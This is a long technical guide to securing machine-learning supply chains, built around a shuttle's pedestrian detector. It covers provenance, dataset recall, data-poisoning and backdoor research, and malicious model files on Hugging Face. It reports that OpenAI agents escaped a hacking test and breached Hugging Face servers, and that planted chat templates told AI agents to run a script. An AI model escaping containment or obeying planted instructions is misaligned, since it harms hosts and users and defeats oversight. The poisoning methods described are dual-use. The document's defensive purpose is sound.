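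They propose dividing the work so that only the training itself depends on a signed statement of how it was done. Steps such as preprocessing and file conversion can give the same output every time, so a checker can repeat them and compare hashes. For the shuttle, an assessor could crop all 12,000 images again and find any that did not match. But an attacker who controlled the training computers could still sign a false statement about the training.

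### What a provenance record contains

A hash does not show where a file came from or what people did to it, so the team also needs a provenance record. The record for the bought images might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Film company, its owner, contract number, date of delivery |
| Collection method | Actors on four closed streets, with fog machines on two; camera 2 metres above the road |
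| Labellers | Eleven people at a subcontractor, using version 3 of the labelling instructions |
| Licence | Permits training and testing, forbids resale |
| Transformations | The film company blurred faces; the shuttle's team cropped every image (program version and settings attached) |
| Versions | Version 1 as delivered; version 2 with 140 corrected labels; a signed manifest for each |

The record is useful even if nobody has tampered with the data. Fog from a machine may scatter light from headlights differently from real fog. Without the second entry, an engineer would have no reason to check whether the detector had learned to recognise machine-made fog instead of real fog.

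Such records can take several formats. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. Datasheets are written for people, while Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, records a dataset's licence, files and structure in fields that a program can read.

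Content credentials cryptographically bind metadata to an individual image or other media file. The metadata can record the file's origin, later edits and the tools used. The NSA recommends content credentials, but notes that users cannot determine from the metadata alone whether the content is true. An image with valid credentials can also still be mislabelled, for example with a bounding box around the wrong object.

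NSA asks organisations to store every lasting change to the data, such as a crop or a change of size, as a new entry with its own documentation, and to have whoever made the change sign it. The entries should go into an append-only ledger, which accepts additions but no edits. In one common design, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who rewrites an old entry must also rewrite all the later ones, and comparing the ledger with a copy kept elsewhere will reveal the change. The software should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

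Training programs often flip or darken images at random in memory and never save the results, so the team should store the settings for these changes with the record of the training run. If the team has to delete images, for example when a licence ends, it should keep the entry that describes them, because models trained on those images may still be in use.

### Signed models and bills of materials

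A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and sometimes program code. Signing schemes for models, such as the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project, hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest, so that nobody can swap a file unnoticed. The project can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an email address or other online identity and records it in a public log.

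An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system. For one of the shuttle's models, it would name the training datasets, any earlier model the team started from and the software libraries, each with a version and preferably a hash. The two main machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as formats for inventories of ordinary software and later gained fields for models and datasets.

The software part of such a list would be too long to keep by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up a complete AI system. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total came to 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code.

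It is hard to say how many organisations use these tools. Neither the original guidance nor the revised version gives usage figures for CycloneDX, SPDX or model signing. The revised version tells organisations to require a bill of materials or equivalent documentation and to prefer models that come with one, but like the original, it describes AI bills of materials as "emerging". In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus still called them "proposed". Their main criticism is that these documents describe items one at a time without connecting them, so a complete bill for one model does not necessarily lead to the bill for its parent. The shuttle's team can avoid this problem in its own records by using each item's hash as its name everywhere.

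### Recalling a bad dataset

Suppose the operator runs 12 shuttles on four versions of the detector. Two years after the purchase, the film company reports that someone altered the foggy-night images before delivery. The team has to find every model derived from those images and every shuttle that runs one of those models. The full history follows.

| Item | Made from | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | The team's own images | – |
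| Training set 2 | Training set 1 and the bought images | – |
| Dark copies | The bought images, darkened | – |
| Training set 3 | Training set 1 and the dark copies | – |
| Model A | Training set 1 | 2 |
| Model B | Training set 2 | 5 |
| Model C | Model B, trained further on images of the harbour | 3 |
| Model D | Training set 3 | 2 |

The team looks for everything made from the bought images, then for everything made from those items, until it finds nothing new. This leads through training set 2 to model B and then to model C, whose own training images came only from the harbour. It also leads through the dark copies and training set 3 to model D. Ten of the 12 shuttles are affected.

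Now suppose the engineer who made the dark copies saved them in a folder called "night extra" without logging how they were made. The search then finds only models B and C, so the team withdraws eight shuttles while the two with model D keep carrying passengers. Hashes do not help, because darkening an image changes its hash completely. A program that compares how images look might match the copies to their originals, but only if someone thinks to run it and the team has kept both sets.

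A cautious team would treat any dataset with an incomplete history as affected. That rule catches model D if the record for "night extra" lists no source, but not if the engineer entered "own camera". A better safeguard is to have the training program reject any file that is missing from the register, and to let files into the register only through the intake procedure or a logged transformation of files already there. The engineer then cannot train on the dark copies without recording where they came from.

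The team also has to check whether any of the bought images ended up in its test data. If they did, the test results of all four models are in doubt, including those of model A. NCSC-NZ says more generally that a comparison against reference data is invalid if someone has compromised that data.

Deleting the bad images does not change a model already trained on them. The team has to retrain model B without them, and then model C from the new model B. In the meantime, it can put model A back into the ten shuttles if model A's tests were sound, and it can keep all 12 shuttles in the depot on foggy nights. The registry of approved model versions, which the revision added, gives the team a tested version to return to. According to AI News, the ETSI standard likewise requires recovery plans that can restore a "known good state" after an attack on a model.

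In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The researchers recommended that developers retire the models trained on it and stop distributing them where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate this because no software linked the dataset to the models that descended from it.

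### Missing records on public hubs

The records on public hubs would not support a recall like the shuttle's. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for models and datasets. Of these, 2,008 named the models they used, but only 308 (8% of all the applications) directly named their datasets. They then used a language model to search the descriptions of applications and models for further datasets, and checked the results by hand. This brought the total to 2,406 datasets, of which only 68 had a recorded link to another dataset.

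Models had better records. Of the 2,975 models that the applications used directly, 42.8% had been fine-tuned, or trained further, from other models. The longest chain was 40 generations deep. The researchers followed the links in both directions and reached 109,211 models, 90.1% of which descended from 161 models. A fault in one of those 161 could therefore reach hundreds of descendants, and the records would often identify the descendants but not the data that went into them.

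These figures reflect only what people recorded. Some datasets without a recorded parent may be original, and many of the applications are small experiments that nobody would put in a vehicle. Still, Ma and colleagues found software libraries fairly easy to trace, because developers list them in a standard file used to install the application. But a model will run without any record of its training data, so developers can omit it without noticing a difference.

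Some companies also have reasons not to disclose this information. Cesarano and Monperrus mention licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets and fear of legal liability. They expect that only regulation or contracts will make disclosure compulsory, perhaps through signed statements that confirm particular facts without revealing the rest. The shuttle's team can require such disclosure in its contract with the film company, but it has no contract with the person who uploaded a free dataset to a hub.

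## Guarding training data against deliberate tampering

Someone who uploads a free dataset may be careless, or may want to sabotage whatever people build from it. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. An attacker doesn't need access to the shuttle or to the computers that train its detector, because the team itself trains the model on the poisoned data.

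### What a poisoner wants

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Random wrong labels in the training data could make the shuttle brake for shadows and overlook people in all kinds of weather. Ordinary tests catch this because the detector's scores fall, unless the attacker has also tampered with the test data.

A targeted attack causes one particular error without changing the model's other behaviour. If someone relabels wheelchair users at dusk as street furniture, the model's average score hardly changes. The shuttle's team would still notice the error because it tests each of the 54 combinations separately.

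A backdoor is harder to find because the detector passes in all 54 combinations if no test image contains the trigger, such as the patterned umbrella. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports this effect in adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit a language model to a task. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% regardless of how many poisoned examples the training data contained.

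### Where an outsider can get in

Anyone can publish text or images on the open web, where programs that collect training data may pick them up. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests this with posts in public discussions that favour one of two rival names. When the posts made up 0.1% of the training text, a small language model preferred the attacker's choice 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Further training on example conversations weakened the effect, especially in larger models, which kept less than 15% of it.

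Attackers can also tamper with training data through purchased labels. An employee of an annotation firm can change a label without altering the image, and an attacker could take a job there to do this.

The third is feedback from use, such as the logs, user ratings and records of later outcomes that Cesarano and Monperrus list. Suppose the shuttle has a button for reporting needless stops, and the operator labels the reported clips "nobody in the path". An attacker could ride the shuttle, have a friend step in front of it with the patterned umbrella, and press the button. Each ride would add a poisoned sample, filmed by the shuttle's own camera and with an accurate record of its origin.

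### What part of a web-scale dataset used to cost

Anybody can tamper with a dataset that consists of links to images if the owner of a linked site stops paying for its domain name. They can buy the domain and serve a different image from the old address.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what it would cost to poison a dataset by buying expired domains that it links to. In 2022 they checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. They also bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, and when they searched two of the datasets, they found no sign that anyone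 had used the method.

To measure the effect on a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. All the images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The researchers tried to make the trained model misclassify one chosen picture and succeeded in 60% of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on snapshots of the site, and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who can predict a visit to within about half an hour can edit the article just before it, and the edit will stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits, and their estimate doesn't account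 for the site's limits on rapid editing or its power to ban users.

These findings describe the web of 2022 and 2023. Six of the datasets have since added hashes of their images, which stop the expired-domain attack, though three newer datasets appeared without them. However, a strict downloader would discard every image that doesn't match its hash, including those with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed only because websites routinely resize or compress images.

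### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers studying the poisoning of language models' training text used to assume that the attacker controls a percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models normally get more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much as the smallest.

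Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

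Fine-tuning a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger showed the same pattern. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length. If 250 are enough whatever the size of the dataset, one person could write them, and a bigger dataset gives that person more places to plant them.

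When the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, random checks also become less effective as the dataset grows. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen documents, and recognises any poisoned one, has a 92% chance of finding at least one if 250 of 100,000 documents are poisoned. If 250 of 10 million are poisoned, the chance is 2.5%. Filters also need a target based on the number of poisoned documents they miss rather than the percentage they catch. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through.

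In May 2025, the NSA recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. But in experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later, mixing extra clean data in with the poison made little difference. Training on clean data after the poison did slowly weaken a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, so the order of the data may matter more than the amount.

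Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues poisoned the data themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters. They also note that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. However, they tested this on fairly small models and with a simpler form of post-training than companies may use.

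### What later experiments add

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a more complex behaviour in agents, which are models that act through software tools, and its models go through full post-training. When 0.1% of the training text was poison, the backdoor worked on about 20% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4%. The lowest share was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study contained. That much poison reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study but had almost no effect here, though each figure comes from a single training run.

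*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they were nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that far fewer examples were enough to make a backdoor reliable in adapters, with 23 needed for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion.

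*Phantom Transfer* (2026) contradicts the claim that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples. In its fine-tuning experiments, 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as 4,000 poisoned samples mixed with 6,000 clean ones, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. Adding clean data would help against an attack of that kind.

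The threshold thus depends on the behaviour, the model and the stage of training, and none of these experiments involved a pedestrian detector. The shuttle's team cannot treat 250 as a safe limit. It should assume that anyone who can supply a few dozen samples might be able to plant a backdoor.

### Restricting and delaying sources

A team can refuse data from any source that strangers can write to. The shuttle's team, for example, might train only on images from its own cameras and from the film company. This defence depends on the team knowing who can change each source, and it fails if one of those people is dishonest or has their account stolen. It also makes the training data less varied, because public datasets may show people and streets that the team's own cameras will never film.

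A team that needs open sources can make an attack slower or more laborious. The NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter all of those sites. This works better for pictures of famous buildings than for pictures of wheelchair users in fog, which may appear on only one site.

Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a while, to give people time to find bad edits, and apply its moderators' corrections before release. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Waiting does not help if an edit looks reasonable and nobody objects to it.

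The shuttle's operator could treat passenger reports the same way. It could keep each clip out of the training data until an employee has watched it, and limit how many clips it accepts from any one passenger.

### Filtering outliers

NSA also advises developers to run anomaly detection before training and remove statistical outliers. This can catch crudely poisoned samples. The gibberish documents in the 250-document study, for example, contained long runs of very improbable text, although Souly and colleagues did not test whether a filter would have removed them.

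The method assumes that poisoned data looks unusual and that good data does not. The first assumption fails when an attacker writes fluent forum posts or gives ordinary photographs the wrong labels. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a secret response that never appeared in its training text, so searching the text for that response would find nothing.

For safety engineers, the second assumption is at least as troublesome, because rare situations are outliers too. Suppose an attacker hides 100 poisoned images among 100,000 of the shuttle's images, and a filter deletes the most unusual 1%. Even if the filter catches all 100, it also deletes 900 genuine images. If those 900 all show half-hidden wheelchair users in night fog, and the dataset had 1,000 such images, only 100 are left. A detector trained on the filtered data may still miss these people, even though the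 poison is gone.

It is safer to have a person examine each image the filter flags before deleting it. The team can also run the filter within each combination, so that it compares foggy images with other foggy images.

### Looking inside the model

Poisoned images that look normal to a person may still leave a trace in the model. Before the detector classifies an image, it converts it into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Images that the model processes in similar ways tend to have similar lists. If an attacker has labelled people with patterned umbrellas as "no pedestrian", the model may base that label on the umbrella, whereas for an empty street it uses the absence of a person. The lists for the umbrella images may then form a separate cluster. The team can inspect the images in that cluster, remove them and retrain the model.

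The approach assumes that poisoned samples form a distinct group and that the team can tell which group is bad. Defenders often suspect the smaller group. But if an attacker concentrates wrong labels in one combination until they outnumber the correct ones there, this rule would discard the correctly labeled samples. An attacker can also design poisoned samples whose internal representations blend in with those of clean data.

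Defences that succeed in published tests may not work when more of the data is poisoned. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have mostly tested attacks and defences with 5% or less of the data poisoned. A dishonest model builder could poison a much larger share.

Some methods examine the finished model instead of sorting the training data. Souly and colleagues list several, including searches for neurons with suspicious activity, attempts to reconstruct the trigger, and classifiers trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Developers can also remove suspicious neurons or fine-tune the model on clean samples, but fine-tuning can be ineffective for large models. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean, because the method may be unable to represent the trigger.

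### Training on partitions and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do not try to find the poison. They limit how far any one sample can spread its influence:

1. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of, say, 50 partitions. The choice depends only on the sample itself, so an attacker cannot move other samples around.
2. The developer trains 50 models, one on each partition. Training must be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random settings, so that a partition without poison always produces the same model.
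3. All 50 models examine each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose the shuttle's 50 models vote on whether a person is in the path, and the result is 34 yes to 16 no. Each poisoned sample an attacker adds lands in one partition, so it can turn at most one yes into a no. Eight such samples, each in a different partition, can at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which does not change the result. Nine can produce a tie, and ten can reverse the decision.

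The general rule is:

guaranteed number of harmless changes = (winning votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner. With 34 votes to 16, the guarantee is eight poisoned samples in the first case and nine in the second. The shuttle's team should count every tie as a person in the path, so that in this example nine poisoned samples could not make the shuttle ignore someone.

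Each added or deleted sample counts as one change. An altered sample counts as two, because its new hash may move it from one partition to another. A guarantee against eight changes therefore covers eight added samples but only four altered ones.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and neither filters nor internal inspection can offer that. But it only ensures that the vote stays the same, and the vote can be wrong even without an attacker. It also does not cover a trigger that would fool a clean model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the assumption that backdoor triggers would not do this. For example, if the umbrella is big enough to hide a child completely, a clean model would miss the child too, so the attacker would not need to poison the data.

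The protection reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs.

| Task | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
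| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Using more models allows wider voting margins in principle, but on photographs and traffic signs the individual models became so inaccurate that their votes scattered and the protection shrank. Digits are simple enough to learn from 50 examples, but pedestrians in fog are harder. Dividing the film company's 12,000 images among 50 models would give each model only 240.

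The method also cannot tolerate more changes than half the number of models. Protection against 250 added samples would take at least 500 models. On the traffic-sign data, each model would train on 78 images for 43 kinds of sign, fewer than two per kind on average.

Training takes less extra computing than one might expect, because each model is trained on so little data. The 50 traffic-sign models needed 2.64 minutes each on one graphics processor, or 132 minutes in all, and a developer can train them in parallel. But for as long as the system is in use, the shuttle's computer has to run 50 models on every image instead of one. Because all 50 use the same camera, they do not replace a separate sensor.

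If the team trusts its images but buys its labels, it can use a variant in which all the models learn general features from all the unlabelled images and only the labels are split between them. With 50 partitions, Levine and Feizi reached 97.09% accuracy on traffic signs and could tolerate 25 changed labels for half of the test images. With 400, they reached 95.80% and could tolerate 176. This variant would suit images from the shuttle's own cameras that an outside firm has labelled, but not images from an unknown source.

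Another option is to put all of a supplier's samples in one partition. A corrupt supplier could then change only one vote, however many samples it delivered. But 49 of the shuttle's 50 models would learn nothing from the film company's fog images, so this works only if many suppliers cover the same situations.

Later research has improved the vote without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each sample to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, these voting schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the individual models learn as much as possible from few samples. Further large gains would then have to come from models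 that need less data.

Developers often reduce the amount of data a model needs by starting from one that somebody else has trained. But if all 50 of the shuttle's models start from the same downloaded weights, an attacker who has altered those weights can influence all 50 votes.

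## Accepting models and files made by others

The shuttle's team still has a good reason to start from downloaded weights, because a public vision model that already recognises edges, wheels and faces needs far fewer new images to become a pedestrian detector. But opening the file may run a hidden program, and the weights may contain planted behaviour. A strict file format removes most of the first risk. Planted behaviour is harder to rule out, because nobody can detect it by reading the weights.

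### How a model file can run a program

Python programmers often save models with a module called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction names a function for Python to call. Legitimate model files use this kind of instruction to rebuild tables of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python calls it while the file loads, before anyone has used the model.

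PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, stores models this way. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, it calls only functions on an approved list unless the user switches the restriction off. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but researchers found a way around it. Such flaws are common enough that the loading software needs updates as much as any other program. Ma and colleagues collected 1,229 reported problems in the libraries behind language-model applications and 325 in the models themselves. The gap is partly due to record-keeping, because public databases list library flaws, while Ma's team had to search user discussions for problems with models.

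Attackers have used pickle on public hubs for years. In February 2024, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes further models, found in 2025, that gave attackers remote control of the machine. The hub scans uploads, but its scanners miss some malicious files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a supposed language model that contained only a malicious pickle file of 10.2 kilobytes. It stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the hub either reported no issue or had not yet run. If this account, which comes from the people who found the file, is right, a check of file size alone could have ruled out the model, because 10.2 kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 weights at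 two bytes each, and the smallest real Qwen2 model has roughly 500 million.

### What weight-only formats prevent, and what they leave open

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, has no instruction for calling a function. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The numbers follow, and the loading program copies them into memory. For example, the first layer of a vision model might have 64 filters that each cover 7 × 7 pixels in three colours. That makes 64 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 9,408 weights, or 37,632 bytes at four bytes each. The program can add up these sizes for every layer and compare the total with the length of the file. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the safetensors loader refuses a file if the declared tables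 do not fill it exactly.

GGUF, a format popular for running language models on home computers, is less strict. Programs that read it ignore anything after the last table, so an attacker can append an entire program without affecting the model. That program does nothing until something else unpacks and starts it.

A weight file usually comes with other files, which can be harmful even if the weights are not. Repositories often include Python scripts for unusual model designs, and some loading tools will run them if the user agrees to trust the publisher. Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that formats each conversation as input for the model. The software usually runs templates in a restricted environment where they cannot access the operating system, but they can still insert instructions that the user never sees. Choosing a model in safetensors format does not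 remove this risk, because the template is stored in a separate file.

Suppose a pedestrian detector outputs class numbers, and its configuration file translates 0 into "person" and 7 into "traffic cone". If someone swaps the two names, the shuttle will treat people as cones, and the hash of the weights will still match. The file may also tell the software to rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. If someone deletes that line, the detector will receive values 255 times too large. A configuration file is short enough for an engineer to read in full, and it should have its own hash.

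### What attackers exploited in 2026

In May, somebody uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied the original's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a bundled script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords and other credentials. A safe weight format would not have protected the victims, because they ran the script themselves.

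The fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names fit one of two machine-generated patterns. It gives no count of infected machines, so the evidence doesn't support Fadilpašić's report, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, that the malware reached more than 240,000 computers. A careful user could have avoided the attack by following the link from OpenAI's own site instead of the trending list, or by refusing to run any script that comes with a model.

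The July attack hit the hub itself and began with a dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers 9 to 13 July. The attacker used a type of data file that can refer to other files, and a server followed the reference and returned its own passwords and keys. The attacker also put code into a template in a dataset's configuration, and the server executed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, had described both methods as ways to run code. The later reconstruction is more precise, and it is the better account because it draws on logs recovered from the attacker.

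The attacker stole credentials from that server and moved into several internal clusters. At first, Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent had carried out the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) traced it to its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking skill and were looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

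A dataset loader that treats configuration as plain text and rejects references to outside files would have blocked both entry routes. Forkast argues that network controls cannot help when the flaw is in the processing program. They could not have prevented the entry, but the agent could have done little next on a server with no useful credentials and no route to other machines. The shuttle's intake computer is isolated for the same reason. The breach also shows why the team should get a model's hash from the publisher's own site instead of the hub.

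In November, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November but notes that fewer people may have downloaded them. Two of the models had a Windows program hidden after the last table of weights. Their chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker changed them so that every answer began with a command. Running the command unpacked and started the hidden program. The other three models had no hidden program, but their template contained a false order to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that had permission to run commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert.

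The original report found all five models online on 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article by 黃 on the Hong Kong news site HK01, dates their removal to 29 November, by which time they had been downloaded 2,807 times. HK01 is the only source for the removal date. The article also describes the early files as completely clean, which contradicts the original report. Anyone who downloaded one of the two models before 26 November has the hidden program on disk, but not the command that starts it.

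Comparing each file's length with its declared contents would have caught two of the five models, and a person reading the templates could have caught all five. Users who pinned a version would also have avoided the harmful update. Five in 3.27 million is a minimum, because the scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden bytes and could not have found behaviour planted in the weights. None of the year's three attacks depended on such behaviour.

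### Why accuracy tests miss planted behaviour

Learning a backdoor hardly affects a model's normal task, so a public benchmark score says little about whether one is present.

The shuttle's test is much stricter than a benchmark, with at least 300 encounters in each of 54 combinations, or 16,200 in all. If one pedestrian in a million carries the patterned umbrella, the chance that the test includes even one of them is about 1.6%. If one does appear, the detector misses that person in all four half-second windows. But the 300 encounters in a combination contain 1,200 windows, and the detector needs to succeed in only 90% of them, so it can miss 120 and still pass. Four more misses would be hard to notice unless someone watched every failed clip and looked for what the people in them had in common.

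Compression can also hide a backdoor. Engineers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a small computer. Researchers have trained language models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after this rounding, by choosing weights that round in a harmful direction. Testing the original download therefore doesn't show whether the rounded version is safe, so the team has to test the exact file that will run in the shuttle.

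### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The team will train the public model further on its own images, but this may not remove a hidden backdoor. Training changes weights to reduce errors on the samples it uses. If none of those samples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so training doesn't push the weights responsible for it in any particular direction. Those weights may still drift enough to break the backdoor. Teams also commonly freeze a model's early layers to save time, which leaves any planted feature in those layers unchanged.

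In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested a situation close to the shuttle's. They planted a backdoor in a model that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained it for Swedish ones. The trigger still lowered the new model's accuracy by an average of 25%. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some of them to hide the behaviour better.

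Other backdoors fade with further training, as one did when Souly and colleagues continued to train on clean data. An attacker who poisons a general vision model also cannot know which outputs a later developer will add, so the effect on a pedestrian detector may be weak or unpredictable. Further training may well help, but the team cannot measure how much without knowing the trigger, so it should not count retraining as evidence that the model is clean.

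### What detection methods can find

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct any trigger hidden in an image model. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer whatever the image shows. If most answers require a pattern that covers half the picture and one needs only a small patch, that patch may be a trigger. The method works less well on faint triggers that cover the whole image. The search is also harder for pedestrian detectors, because they output boxes at many positions instead of one answer, and the attacker may want to make a box disappear.

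The most notable recent results concern language models. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training samples, so the scanner extracts fragments of memorised text, then tests which ones produce unusual patterns inside the model and in its output. It recovered working triggers from a range of models. However, it requires access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It was also built for text, so it does not directly help with models that process camera images.

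In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The experiment was small, with only one model, but it suggests that a buyer should prefer a publisher who releases the training data along with the weights.

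No scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of outside testing will reveal. Real attackers may be far less sophisticated, so scanning is still worthwhile.

### An acceptance procedure for the shuttle's team

The team has chosen a public vision model and wants to train it further. The checks below start with the quick, safe ones and end with the slow, uncertain ones, so that most bad candidates fail before anyone opens a file. All the thresholds are invented.

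| Step | Check | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publisher | Reach the repository through a link on the publisher's own site. Find out who trained the model and on what data. | The account is anonymous or imitates another, or nobody documents the training data. |
| 2. File list | Read the list of files before downloading any. | The weights exist only as a pickle file, or the model needs a bundled script. |
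| 3. Version | Download one fixed version and compare its hashes with those on the publisher's site. | Any hash differs, or the publisher offers none. |
| 4. Structure | On the isolated computer, compare the file's length and number of weights with the published design. Read the configuration line by line. | There are extra bytes, missing tables or settings that nobody can explain. |
| 5. Loading | Load the weights with the team's own code and log every attempt to use the network or open other files. | The log contains any attempt that the team's code did not make. |
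| 6. Published results | Repeat the publisher's accuracy test. | The result differs from the published figure by more than one percentage point. |
| 7. Trigger search | Run a trigger-reconstruction tool and add suspicious patterns to test images. | A small pattern changes the output far more often than a plain patch of the same size. |
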